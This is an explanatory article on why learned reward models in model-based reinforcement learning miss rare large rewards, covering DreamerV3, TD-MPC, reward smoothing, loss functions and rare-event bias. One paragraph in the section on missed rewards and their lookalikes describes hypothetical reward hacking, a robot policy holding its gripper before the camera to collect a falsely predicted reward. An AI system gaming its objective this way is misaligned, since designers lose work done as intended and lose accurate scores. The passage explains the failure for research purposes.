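# Learned reward models that miss rare rewards, and the policies trained on them

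## Reward functions, reward models and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by scoring what it does. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In many current systems, however, the reward used in training comes from a *reward model*, which is separate software that has learned from past examples to predict reward. A reward model can mistakenly predict little or nothing where a rare, large reward is due. An agent trained on such predictions may never learn to pursue that reward, even though its designers wrote the correct rule for assigning it. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) argue in *DreamSmooth* that researchers had largely overlooked the accuracy of reward prediction while they worked on other parts of these systems.

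### The basic terms

Lee and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated robot arm at a desk, using a modified version of the RoboDesk benchmark. The arm had to do three tasks in order: push a block into a bin, push another block off the table, and press a green button. At each *timestep*, the agent receives a camera image, moves the arm and gets a reward. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network.

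The *reward function* is the rule, written by designers or supplied by the environment, that scores each step or outcome. At the desk, the arm receives roughly 0 to 10 at every timestep, depending on how near the objects are to their targets and whether the arm is reaching for the objects. It also receives a bonus of 300 for each task it completes. The per-timestep score is a *dense reward*, which arrives at nearly every step. The bonus is a *sparse reward*, which is zero at almost every step and large at a few. Designers often add dense terms because an agent that receives no reward until the end of a long task has little to learn from. *CoupVisor* (2026), a paper on a game-playing system, supplements the objective of winning with rewards for gaining coins and keeping influence.

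An agent should not simply grab the largest reward available at the next step, so its target is the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. With $\gamma = 0.997$, a common setting, a bonus of 300 is worth about 291 if it is ten steps away and about 222 if it is a hundred steps away. The desk episodes run to 300 decisions, and a bonus at the end is still worth about 122. Discounting alone is therefore a poor explanation for an arm that neglects the later tasks.

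Agents also learn from old experience, which is kept in a *replay buffer*. The buffer records the state, action, reward and next state for each past step, and training draws random batches from it. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) credits the replay buffer to Lin's 1992 work.

### Why train on predicted reward

Many methods train the policy directly on the rewards in the buffer. Engineers turn to a predictor when that is impractical or impossible.

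Sometimes real rewards are hard to collect. A robot has to move to earn one, and a half-trained robot may damage itself or something nearby. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) cite the slowness and danger of real-world practice as a reason to train agents from recorded data alone. In other cases, nobody can write the reward down. A person has to judge whether a summary is helpful, for example, and people cannot judge every attempt used in training. Engineers therefore collect a limited number of judgements and train a model to predict the rest.

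Neither difficulty applies to the desk robot, because its reward function is already written and the simulator can compute it at every step with very little computation. The robot needs a reward predictor because of how it is trained. *Model-based* reinforcement learning fits a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what follows an action, and lets the agent practise inside it. This practice produces *imagined rollouts*, which are sequences of states and rewards that the models generate without any action in the environment. The environment cannot score these steps because they never took place. The designers cannot easily apply their written rule to them either, because the rule measures distances between objects, and the world model represents the desk as a vector of learned numbers, none of which is labelled as the block's position. A reward model has to score those vectors instead.

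### The DreamerV3 loop

DreamerV3 is a model-based system that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. They ran it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a hand-built sequence of lessons. Its training repeats six steps.

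1. The policy network, or *actor*, runs in the real environment and samples each action without planning ahead.
2. The program writes every step to the replay buffer: the image, the action, the reward, and a flag for whether the episode continued.
3. Batches from the buffer train the world model. An encoder compresses each image into a short code, and a recurrent network combines the code with a memory of earlier steps. From this combined state, further networks learn to predict the next code, the reward and the continuation flag. The network that predicts reward is the reward model.
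4. The program takes stored moments as starting points and runs the world model forward for 16 steps, with the actor choosing the actions. The reward model supplies a reward at each step.
5. A network called the *critic* learns to predict the return from each imagined state.
6. The actor shifts towards actions that lead to higher returns in the imagined rollouts. A small extra term favours randomness, so that the actor keeps trying new things.

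Sixteen steps is short against a 300-decision episode, and the critic extends the view. Its training target is

$$R^\lambda_t = \hat r_t + \gamma \hat c_t\left[(1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\right], \qquad R^\lambda_T = v(s_T),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $\hat c_t$ the predicted continuation flag and $v$ the critic's own estimate. The constant $\lambda$, set at 0.95, fixes how far the target leans on the rest of the rollout and how far on the critic's estimate of the next state. At the end of the rollout the critic's estimate stands in for everything beyond.

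This formula contains no recorded rewards. Lee and colleagues point out that data from the environment train only the world model and the reward model, and that the critic gets its whole training signal through the reward model. Suppose the buffer holds fifty episodes in which the arm pushed the block off the table and received 305, a bonus of 300 plus a dense reward of 5, but the reward model outputs 5 for those same moments. However often the arm pushes the block off the table in imagination, it earns only 5 each time. The critic is never trained on a return that includes the bonus, so it doesn't assign higher values to the states leading up to the push, and the actor doesn't learn to seek them.

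This isolation applies to the 2023 design. The settings for a later version of Hafner and colleagues' paper add a critic loss on replayed data, weighted 0.3 compared with 1 for the main loss. This gives replayed data a second, narrower route to influence the critic.

Rewards differ greatly in size from task to task, so DreamerV3 compresses them with the function $\text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$ before the reward model learns to predict them. A reward of 10 becomes 2.4 and a reward of 300 becomes 5.7. The reward model's output weights also start at zero, because Hafner and colleagues noticed that random starting weights could produce large predicted rewards and delay learning. The model therefore predicts zero everywhere at first, and misses each rare reward until it learns to predict it.

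### Planning with predicted rewards

TD-MPC, which Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) describe in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, learns a value function $Q(z,a)$ that estimates the return after taking action $a$ in state $z$. The training target for $Q$ uses the reward recorded in the buffer, so a bonus that the reward model misses can still affect the value function.

The reward model comes back in when the agent chooses what to do. At each decision TD-MPC samples 512 candidate action sequences, each five steps long in the standard setting, and scores them by

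$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{4} \gamma^t \hat R(z_t, a_t) + \gamma^5 Q(z_5, a_5),$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted reward. It keeps the 64 best, samples new candidates around them, repeats this for several rounds, carries out only the first action of the result, and then plans afresh.

Predicted reward covers the next five steps and the value function covers everything later, so missing a bonus distorts planning when the bonus is within those five steps. If the arm is three steps away from pushing the block off the table, the reward model leaves out the 300 bonus for a plan that finishes the push, and the value of the plan's final state excludes the bonus because it has already been collected. A plan that holds the block at the table's edge ends in a state whose value still includes the 300, provided that $Q$ has learned it. Holding the block therefore scores higher, both now and at the next decision.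 This is a deduction from the scoring rule, not an observed result, but it shows why an accurate reward model is still needed when values are learned from real rewards.

Newer systems also depend on learned reward predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) describes TD-MPC2 as planning, like its predecessor, with predicted rewards and an estimate of the value beyond them. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains its agent in imagined rollouts, using the average prediction of several reward networks as the reward. Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues built to learn Minecraft from a fixed dataset, improves its policy only on imagined rollouts scored by a learned reward model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still presents DreamerV3 as representative of its class.

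### From intention to behaviour

When a system includes a reward model, the phrase "what the agent is trained to do" can mean four things, which people sometimes confuse.

| Level | At the desk |
|---|---|
| What the designers want | One block in the bin, the other off the table, the button pressed, in that order |
| The reward function they write | Roughly 0 to 10 per step for closeness and reaching, and 300 for each completed task |
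| The reward model | A network's estimate of that reward, computed from the world model's states |
| The resulting behaviour | What the arm does once training ends |

A mismatch can arise between any two neighbouring levels. Lee and colleagues describe a block-pushing task that gives its large reward when the block first touches the bin. Under such a rule, the agent would receive the bonus even if the block hit the rim and bounced out, so the reward function would not match what the designers wanted. The reward function may instead be correct while the reward model omits the bonus. Or the reward model may be accurate and the arm still perform badly, because training stopped too early or because real blocks slide in ways that the world model does not predict. *Reward misspecification* is the general term for a mismatch between the objective an agent is trained on and the intended one, although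 it is debatable which of these mismatches the term should cover. In the RoboDesk experiments, the reward function was correct but the reward model was not, and the DreamerV3 agent got stuck at the first task.

### Missed rewards and their lookalikes

If the arm puts a block in the bin and then stops, an observer cannot tell why. The cause may be a *missed reward*, or false negative, which is a real reward that the reward model predicts as zero or far too low. Or the arm may never have pushed the other block off the table during training, so the buffer contains no bonus for that task and the reward model had no example to learn from. This is an exploration failure, and the usual remedies are to make the agent try more things or to show it demonstrations. These remedies may not help when the bonus is already in the buffer and the reward model misses it.

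Lee and colleagues tested MBPO, an older model-based algorithm, on the desk tasks and on a simulated hand that must turn a block to a series of orientations. Starting from scratch, MBPO earned no meaningful reward on either. They then filled its replay buffer with episodes from fully trained DreamerV3 agents, 100 for the hand and 68 for the desk, so that it no longer had to find the rewards by itself. It still failed at both. When they also applied *reward smoothing*, which spreads each recorded reward over neighbouring timesteps before training the reward model, MBPO learned the hand's first orientation. This suggests that reward prediction was the remaining obstacle. The evidence is modest because each curve summarises three runs, and smoothing changes the rewards the policy learns from as well as making them easier to predict.

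When tasks must be done in a fixed order, a missed reward can also cause exploration to fail on later tasks. If the reward model omits the bonus for pushing the block off the table, the arm seldom pushes it off. It then seldom gets the chance to press the button, so the bonus for the button may never enter the buffer.

A *false reward*, or false positive, is a reward predicted where none is due. Suppose the reward model outputs 300 whenever the gripper hides the bin from the camera. A policy trained on this model will learn to hold the gripper in front of the lens. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well on its training objective without doing what the designers wanted. A policy can also hack a written reward function, as an arm would if it learned to bounce blocks off the rim of the bin. With a false reward, the policy learns to reach the situations where the model wrongly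 predicts reward, and its imagined returns rise well above the real ones. A missed reward gives the policy nothing to exploit, so it keeps collecting whatever reward the model does predict, which at the desk may be the dense rewards and the bonus for the bin.

Someone with access to the buffer can separate most of these cases by running the reward model over stored episodes and comparing its predictions with the recorded rewards at each step. If the model predicts a reward near zero where the buffer records a bonus, it has missed a reward. If it predicts a large reward where the buffer records zero, the predicted reward is false. If no stored episode contains the bonus, the agent never found it. The check is weaker for false rewards, because the model may predict them in states that the agent has visited only in imagination, which are not recorded in the buffer.

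## A robot that stops after its first task

Lee and colleagues took the desk in their experiments from *RoboDesk* (Kannan, Hafner and colleagues, 2021), a public benchmark with nine separate tasks, such as opening a drawer or lifting a ball, and rewards between 0 and 1. They joined three of these tasks into the fixed sequence and added the completion bonuses. An episode lasts 2,400 simulator steps, and the program repeats each action for eight steps, so the policy makes 300 decisions per episode.

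The bonus of 300 is large compared with the dense reward at any one decision, but over a whole episode the dense reward can exceed all the bonuses combined. An arm that somehow earned 8 at every decision would collect 2,400 without finishing any task, while the three bonuses total 900. The best policy earns both, but an agent that never receives the bonuses still has plenty of dense reward to optimise, and that alone can add up to a high score.

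### What the reward model left out

Lee and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on the desk, ran the trained agent for an episode, and plotted the predicted and real rewards at every step. The real reward spiked whenever the arm completed a task, but the predicted reward missed some of those spikes. The reward model did not reliably detect completion of the second task, and the policy did not progress past the first.

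The arm stops after the first task because the reward model misses the bonus for the second. The critic's value for a state includes the rewards that come afterwards, so without that bonus the critic assigns a low value to everything beyond the first task. The actor then has little to gain by moving on.

How little depends on the dense rewards on either side of the finish. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the arm is about to complete a task, and hovering just short of completion pays 8 a step. Completing the task starts a new one, for which the arm is badly placed, so it earns only 2 a step for the first 20 steps. After that it is well placed again and earns 8. Finishing therefore costs

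$$20 \times (8 - 2) = 120.$$

Discounting at 0.997 a step reduces the loss from finishing slightly, to about 117. A bonus of 300 therefore makes finishing the better choice by about 180, but if the predicted bonus is near zero, finishing is worse by about 120, and a policy trained on those predictions learns to hover.

This can happen even if the reward model detects some completions. If it detects one in three, the average predicted bonus is 100, which is still too small to make finishing worthwhile. If it detects half, the average is 150, which is enough. In this example the threshold is about 40%, so a modest improvement in reward prediction could abruptly change the policy's behaviour.

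It is unclear whether the real desk rewards hovering in this way, because Lee and colleagues do not say how the dense reward changes when one task ends and the next begins. The original benchmark allows a rough check. It adds up the reward over repeated actions, so eight repeats give at most 8 per decision, which fits the range on the modified desk. In the bin task, half of the dense reward is for the gripper being close to the block and half is for the block being in the bin. A gripper resting beside a block outside the bin would therefore earn about 4 per decision.

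Suppose that the modified desk keeps these formulas and switches to the next one each time a task is completed. Once the first block is in the bin, a gripper 40 centimetres from the second block would earn about 2.4, rising to 3.2 when it reached the block. Finishing the first task would then reduce the dense reward, as in the illustration, but finishing the second would not, because the button task starts at about 3.6 from the same distance and gives up to 6 for closeness alone. On these assumptions, hovering could explain why a policy tends not to finish the first task, but would be a poor explanation for failing to finish the second.

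The robot may also stop for a simpler reason that doesn't involve hovering. Without the bonus, completing the second task is worth only slightly more than leaving it undone, so the actor gets a weak training signal that ordinary errors in the critic's estimates can outweigh.

### Rocks beside the truck

The same problem appeared in Earthmoving, a very different simulation in which the agent controls a machine that has to pick up rocks and tip them into a dump truck. Lee and colleagues found that the reward model failed to predict the reward for dumping and that the trained policy often dropped the rocks beside the truck.

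The agent had learned to collect rocks and carry them towards the truck, but it lacked precision in the final step that matters, dumping them. A reward model that misses the dumping reward would fail to teach that precision. If rocks in the truck and rocks on the ground both lead to a predicted reward near zero, the critic gets almost no signal for ranking one above the other. To an observer, this would look like clumsiness or poor control of the machine.

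In the third task, Hand, the simulated hand turns a block to one goal orientation after another and receives a brief spike of reward for reaching each. The reward model failed to predict these spikes too. Lee and colleagues report that in every environment they plotted, the model predicted no reward for some successful completions. These environments include the survival game Crafter, discussed in a later section.

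These plots show that the reward model missed rewards the agent earned, but not that the omissions caused the poor behaviour. Something else, such as a world model that blurs small objects, could have caused both the weak policy and the weak reward model. To tell these possibilities apart, Lee and colleagues had to change the reward predictions and see whether the behaviour changed with them.

### Spreading the reward over time

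Their intervention was reward smoothing. Before the reward model sees an episode, the program replaces each recorded reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i \, r_{\text{clip}(t+i,\,0,\,T)}, \qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i = 1.$$

Here $r_t$ is the recorded reward at step $t$, $\tilde r_t$ is the smoothed reward that replaces it, and $L$ is the number of steps the average extends in each direction. The weights $f_i$ form the *kernel*, which determines how the reward is spread. The clip function reuses the reward at step 0 or $T$ when the average would extend past the start or end of the episode. Because the weights add up to 1, smoothing spreads a reward over time without changing its total, except near the ends of the episode.

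Lee and colleagues tried three kernels:

- *Gaussian* smoothing uses a bell curve, with $f_i$ proportional to $e^{-i^2/2\sigma^2}$. A larger $\sigma$ gives a wider spread.
- *Uniform* smoothing gives equal weight $1/\delta$ to each of the $\delta$ steps in a window centred on the current one.
- An *exponential moving average* uses only past rewards. It can be computed step by step as $\tilde r_t = \alpha r_t + (1-\alpha)\tilde r_{t-1}$, so a reward appears at once and then fades.

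The table shows what each kernel does to a bonus of 300 in the middle of an episode, with example settings of $\sigma = 3$, $\delta = 9$ and $\alpha = 0.3$.

| Kernel | 4 steps before | 2 steps before | At completion | 2 steps after | 4 steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 16 | 32 | 40 | 32 | 16 |
| Uniform | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Moving average | 0 | 0 | 90 | 44 | 22 |

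A smoothed bonus is much lower than the original spike but still well above a dense reward of 0 to 10. Smoothing also reduces the penalty for timing errors. A model that predicts a 300-point spike one step too late incurs a large penalty at two steps, and together these can exceed the penalty for leaving the spike out (the arithmetic is in the next section). When the bonus is smoothed, a prediction that is one step late has only a small error at each step.

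The change takes only a few lines of code. When an episode ends, the added code smooths its rewards before the program writes the episode to the replay buffer. The smoothing has to wait until the episode ends because the Gaussian and uniform kernels use rewards from steps after the one being smoothed. Everything after that, including the reward model, the critic and the actor, runs as before.

### What changed when the rewards were smoothed

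With smoothing, the reward model stopped omitting most of the bonuses, and its predictions followed the smoothed rewards closely. Lee and colleagues report a task completion rate up to three times as high as plain DreamerV3's on the modified desk, though this is the best case and may not be typical. Smoothing also raised performance on Earthmoving and Hand.

Gaussian smoothing generally worked best on these three tasks, with uniform smoothing close behind, and the moving average helped less. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first two did better because they let the model predict a reward early or late, while the moving average only lets it predict late.

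Lee and colleagues also added smoothing to TD-MPC, the planning algorithm described earlier, and tested it on Hand with camera images and with direct readings of the simulator's state. They report that TD-MPC solved the task only with smoothing. MBPO improved less, since it learned only the hand's first orientation.

Smoothing improved performance on tasks where the reward model had been missing large, rare rewards, but left it about the same on two standard collections of tasks, Atari games and the DeepMind Control Suite. This suggests that smoothing helps because it corrects the missed rewards. If it helped for some general reason, such as making training more stable, it would probably have improved performance on the standard tasks too.

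### Did reward prediction cause the stall?

The DreamerV3 result is the strongest evidence for a causal reading, because in the 2023 design recorded rewards reach the critic and actor only through the learned models. Smoothing those rewards can therefore change the policy's behaviour only by changing what the models learn.

Smoothing could still improve behaviour in more than one way. The reward predictor and the rest of the world model train together, so a smoothed target may also improve the internal representation of the scene. When a bonus appears at only one step in 300, the image encoder gets very little training signal for recording whether a block has left the table, and spreading the bonus over nine steps increases that signal. The arm might then improve partly because the world model represents the block better, and not only because the reward prediction is more accurate.

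Smoothing also changes the reward itself. Under the Gaussian kernel in the table, the agent receives 16 of the 300 units of reward four steps before it completes the task, and more as it gets closer. This early reward acts as an additional dense reward that guides the arm over the last few steps. Some of the improvement could come from that guidance rather than from making the reward easier to predict.

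The moving average helps to separate these effects because it gives no reward before completion. It still improved on plain DreamerV3, which suggests that early guidance does not fully explain the improvement from smoothing. Its gain was smaller, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the kernel's lower tolerance for early predictions, but the lack of guidance before completion would have the same effect.

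The TD-MPC result is weaker evidence about reward prediction than it appears. TD-MPC's value function and reward model both trained on the smoothed rewards in the buffer, so either one could account for the success on Hand. The result does show that the benefit of smoothing does not depend on anything specific to DreamerV3.

The small number of runs also limits the conclusion. Lee and colleagues trained each agent three times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values and random choices. Even if smoothing had no effect, all three smoothed runs would beat all three plain ones by chance once in 20 comparisons, because there are 20 ways to divide six runs between the two groups and only one puts the best three in the smoothed group. Agreement across three quite different tasks makes chance a less plausible explanation, but the experiments could still share a problem,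 such as tasks chosen because their rewards were hard to predict. All the results also come from one research group.

A more direct test would leave the recorded rewards unchanged and correct only the predictions at the moments the model misses. If the arm then went on to the second task, neither early guidance nor a change in the reward's timing could explain it. Without such a test, it is reasonable to conclude that missed rewards contributed substantially to the stall in DreamerV3, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting the missed rewards and how much came from the other effects of smoothing. The Crafter result is another reason for caution, because smoothing improved the predictions there while the agent's scores tended to fall.

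### Later tests and uses

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested smoothing on a different kind of problem and found no significant gain. In *SLOPE*, they added Gaussian smoothing with $\sigma = 8$ to MoDem, a model-based algorithm that starts from demonstrations and plans with predicted rewards. They tested it on robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, where the agent receives 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

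Their explanation is that an accurate reward model may be of little use in such tasks. When the only reward comes at the goal, a perfect model predicts zero almost everywhere. A planner that looks a few steps ahead then gives all its candidate plans about the same score, so it selects the "best" ones more or less at random and averages them into noise. Smoothing with $\sigma = 8$ places about 95% of the reward within 16 steps of success, so it cannot guide an arm that is much further away.

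The Meta-World result conflicts less with the desk results than it seems to. Li and colleagues list DreamSmooth as a method that uses dense and sparse rewards together. On the desk, the dense reward brings the arm close to each goal, and the bonus then has to make the final step worthwhile. Smoothing can repair a missed bonus, but it cannot replace the dense reward that gets the arm close to the goal. The Meta-World test therefore narrows where smoothing is likely to help, but it is little evidence of whether missed rewards caused the stall at the desk. The researchers who ran it were also proposing a competing method, and they tested their own version of smoothing inside another algorithm.

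Li and colleagues instead train the reward model on the real reward plus the change in estimated value from one state to the next, so each step towards a distant goal earns some reward. They also bias the value estimates upwards, so that a few successes are not averaged away among many failures.

A separate experiment suggests that smoothing can do harm when some rewards are negative. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies agents that choose both a type of action and its numerical settings, such as "move" and a distance. Its version of smoothing is meant to make the reward model score more states highly. It helped in most environments but lowered performance in the hardest, a movement task called Hard Move (8). According to the paper, smoothing negative rewards drew the agent towards states it should have avoided. The paper also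 says that smoothing too early in training could teach the agent an inaccurate reward function, and reports improvement when smoothing began after training had stabilised.

*CompilerDream* (2024) applies smoothing outside robotics. It trains a world model of a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. The agent chooses a sequence of optimisation steps to shorten the program. Most steps leave the instruction count unchanged, so rewards are sparse, and a few steps account for much of the total. The system therefore trains its reward predictor on rewards that decay exponentially after each gain, while keeping an episode's total roughly the same. The designers did this because they expected the model to have trouble predicting isolated spikes. Their method resembles the moving average that Lee and colleagues tried on the desk for a similar reason.

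## Why the reward model predicted zero

The trained arm earned completion bonuses, so the replay buffer contained examples of them, but the reward model still missed some. Lee and colleagues suspect that timing is the main reason. The model may recognise that the arm is finishing a task but be unable to tell at which step the bonus will arrive. Predicting the bonus at the wrong step then adds more to the *loss*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, than predicting no bonus. This explains why sharp spikes vanish from the predictions, but not why the whole bonus vanishes. Whether the whole bonus vanishes also depends on how DreamerV3 turns its prediction into a number, how many examples it learns from, and how much of its training goes into images.

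### A bonus on one of ten similar steps

When a block drops into the bin, the camera images just before and just after first contact are nearly identical. Lee and colleagues note that even a person would struggle to pick the right one. In Earthmoving, the camera angle hides the moment the rocks first touch the truck.

Suppose that ten consecutive steps look the same to the reward model and that a bonus of 300 falls on one of them, each being equally likely. A common loss for training reward models is the squared error, added up over the steps. The model has three obvious options:

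- It can predict 0 at every step. It is then wrong by 300 at one step, which costs $300^2 = 90{,}000$.
- It can predict 300 at one step and 0 at the others. One time in ten this is exactly right and costs nothing. Otherwise the model misses the real bonus and also predicts one where there is none, which costs $90{,}000 + 90{,}000 = 180{,}000$. The average cost is 162,000.
- It can predict 30 at every step, which costs $9 \times 30^2 + 270^2 = 81{,}000$.

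Lee and colleagues say that predicting zero gives a lower loss than a sharp guess. A spike predicted one step late gives twice the loss of no spike, so a sharp guess is worth making only if the model can find the right step more than half the time.

However, a flat prediction of 30 has a lower squared error than either. Squared error is lowest at the *conditional mean*, which is the average reward across situations the model can't tell apart. Here that average is 30, and ten predictions of 30 add up to the full 300. With squared error, then, uncertainty about timing should spread the bonus out without removing it, and the critic of a policy trained on these predictions would still learn that finishing the task is valuable.

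A network may still fail to learn the flat prediction, because doing so reduces the loss by only 10% compared with predicting zero. With a hundred similar steps, the reduction would be 1%. Early in training, other errors in the reward predictions could easily outweigh such a small difference.

With smoothing, predicting the bonus at roughly the right time is far better than predicting zero. A nine-step uniform kernel turns the bonus into a reward of 33 at each of nine steps. A model that predicts this pattern one step late is wrong by 33 at two steps, for a total squared error of about 2,200, compared with 10,000 for predicting zero throughout.

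### Mean and median

Some losses do make zero the best prediction. One is *absolute error*, which adds up the sizes of the errors without squaring them. In the same example, predicting zero gives a total error of 300, while a flat 30 gives $9 \times 30 + 270 = 540$, and a random sharp guess also averages 540. The median minimises absolute error, and the median reward at each step is zero because nine times out of ten there is no bonus. More training would not help. The best prediction stays at zero until the model assigns more than 50% probability to the bonus falling on a particular step.

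On the modified RoboDesk, Lee and colleagues compared absolute error (L1), squared error (L2) and the *two-hot* loss that DreamerV3 normally uses. L1 made task performance significantly worse, as would be expected if the reward model was predicting medians. Reward prediction remained difficult with L2. Smoothing improved performance with all three losses.

The comparison also shows a gap in the timing argument. Lee and colleagues stated their hypothesis in terms of squared error, but the DreamerV3 agent that stalled at the desk used the two-hot loss, which penalises prediction errors differently.

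### How DreamerV3 turns a distribution into a number

With the two-hot loss, the network outputs a probability for each of 255 reward levels, or *buckets*. The program compresses each recorded reward with symlog, the logarithmic function described earlier, which turns 300 into 5.71. It then divides a total weight of 1 between the two nearest buckets, giving more to the closer one. Training pushes the network's probabilities towards these weights.

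Two-hot training suits uncertain bonuses well because the network can represent both possible outcomes. In the ten-step example, the best output puts 90% of the probability at zero and 10% near 300. Hafner and colleagues report that two-hot training sped up the critic's learning, especially with sparse rewards, and they also used it for the reward predictor.

The policy's training needs a single number, though, and the January 2023 version of their paper computes it as

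$$\hat r = \text{symexp}\left(\sum_i p_i b_i\right), \qquad \text{symexp}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\left(e^{|x|}-1\right).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of bucket $i$, $b_i$ is its position on the compressed scale, and symexp reverses the compression. The paper gives this formula for the critic and says the reward predictor uses the same approach.

The formula averages the rewards while they are still compressed. For a 10% chance of 300, the average is $0.1 \times 5.71 = 0.571$, and reversing the compression gives 0.77, although the true average is 30. Over the ten steps, the predictions add up to less than 8 out of 300. A reward model could therefore learn the right probabilities and still pass almost nothing to the critic. These numbers are calculated from the published formulas, and Hafner and colleagues do not report them as a finding.

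The formula misses a smaller share of the true average as the model becomes more certain of the bonus. At a 50% chance, it gives 16 when the true average is 150. At 90% it gives 169 instead of 270, and at certainty it gives the full 300. Adding a dense reward at the same steps makes little difference. If every step also gives a reward of 5, the formula gives 7.9 at a 10% chance of the bonus, when the true average is 35.

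In the earlier illustration of the stalled arm, finishing a task was worthwhile only if the predicted bonus exceeded about 120. An ordinary average would reach that threshold if the model assigned the bonus a 40% probability at one step, but the January 2023 formula would require about 84%.

A later version of the DreamerV3 paper instead spaces the buckets exponentially and averages their uncompressed values, so a 10% chance of a reward of 300 gives a prediction of 30. Lee and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 and cite the earlier January version, so their agent probably averaged the compressed values and then uncompressed the result.

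The next table compares the best possible prediction under each scheme for the ten-step example, in which the real bonus is 300.

| Loss and read-out | At each step | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on raw rewards | 30 | 300 |
| Absolute error, on raw or compressed rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error on compressed rewards | 0.77 | 7.7 |
| Two-hot, averaging before reversing the compression | 0.77 | 7.7 |
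| Two-hot, averaging after reversing the compression | 30 | 300 |

Lee and colleagues compressed the rewards when they compared losses, so their L2 model minimised squared error on the compressed scale. If their two-hot model averaged before undoing the compression, every loss they tried would discard most of an uncertain bonus, even with perfect training. We can't tell from their results how the arm would behave with a scheme that preserves the average.

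Switching to squared error on raw rewards can make training diverge when the rewards are large, which is partly why Hafner and colleagues introduced the compression. Averaging after reversing the compression avoids this risk, so it is the more informative alternative to test.

The success of smoothing fits this explanation as well as it fits the timing argument, because smoothing averages the rewards over time before the program compresses them. In the example of ten similar steps, with a nine-step uniform kernel, a smoothed reward of 33 is present at any given step about 70% of the time. The January 2023 formula then gives about 11 per step, or 109 in total, which is still well short of 300 but about 14 times the total without smoothing.

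### Too few examples, or too small a network

Each completed task produces one bonus, so a desk episode has at most three bonuses across its 300 decisions. The reward model might miss them simply because they are so rare.

Lee and colleagues tested this by *oversampling*. Half the time, the program chose a training sequence with a sparse reward, and otherwise it chose a sequence at random from the whole buffer. The agent did better than plain DreamerV3 but learned more slowly than with Gaussian smoothing. Lee and colleagues conclude that imbalance in the data contributes to the problem but is not the only cause. They also point out that oversampling, unlike smoothing, requires someone to specify which rewards count as sparse.

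Timing may also matter, which would explain why the improvement was only partial. A sequence that contains the bonus also contains the similar steps around it, so training on the sequence more often gives the model more examples without identifying which step earns the bonus.

The result is hard to interpret because oversampling changes the data for the entire world model. If the same batches supplied the starting points for imagined rollouts, the actor would have trained more often near the end of a task, and might have improved for that reason even if the reward predictions had stayed the same.

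Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of an event, has a related problem. It tends to underestimate that probability when the event is rare. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) examines this problem in data such as records of war between pairs of countries. In its example, 1,042 of the 303,814 observations, or 0.34%, were of pairs at war.

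The bias arises because a few events give a poor picture of the range of conditions in which events occur. Suppose wars become more likely as tension between two countries rises. A handful of recorded wars will probably not include one that broke out at unusually low tension, whereas the many peaceful pairs show clearly how high tension can go without war. The fitted boundary between war and peace therefore ends up too far towards high tension. For a simple model with one explanatory variable and a known slope, King and Zeng approximate the bias in the constant term as

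$$E(\hat\beta_0 - \beta_0) \approx \frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\,\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $\bar\pi$ the average probability of an event. For rare events this is close to $-0.5$ divided by the number of events. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, makes the same point less formally: what matters is the number of events, not their share of the data. By his examples, 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem, while 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty.

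The formula gives only a small bias for the desk. Fifty episodes with one bonus each contain 50 events in 15,000 decisions, about the same proportion as the wars. The predicted odds of a bonus would be about 1% too low. With only five bonuses in the buffer, they would be about 10% too low, which is still far from a prediction of zero.

In King and Zeng's simulations, the effect was sometimes larger. With 20,000 observations and events in 0.15% of them, their corrected method changed the predicted probability by up to 1.8 percentage points on average, or about 5 units of a 300-unit bonus. The ratio between the risks in two situations changed by 53.5%, so the bias can matter a great deal when the probabilities are small.

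Logistic regression with a constant term also cannot leave rare events out of its predictions entirely, because its predicted probabilities must average to the observed rate of events in the training data. If they are too low in some situations, they are too high in others.

These figures are for logistic regression, so they are only a guide to how a reward model behaves. King and Zeng expected larger effects in models with many parameters, including neural networks, but did not test this. Successive steps in an episode also resemble each other, so 15,000 decisions contain less information than 15,000 independent observations would. Small-sample bias may worsen the under-prediction of a bonus the arm has just begun to earn, but it is unlikely to explain predictions near zero once the buffer contains dozens of examples of it.

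The reward network might instead be too small to learn the pattern. Lee and colleagues enlarged it from 4 layers of 768 units to 5 layers of 1,024 and then 6 layers of 1,280, leaving the rest of the world model unchanged. The largest version has more than four times as many weights between its hidden layers as the smallest. Without smoothing, the extra size barely changed performance, and all three versions did worse than the agent trained with smoothing.

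This is good evidence that the reward network itself did not lack capacity. But its input is the world model's compressed state, and extra capacity cannot recover information that the encoder has left out.

### Images and rewards in one model

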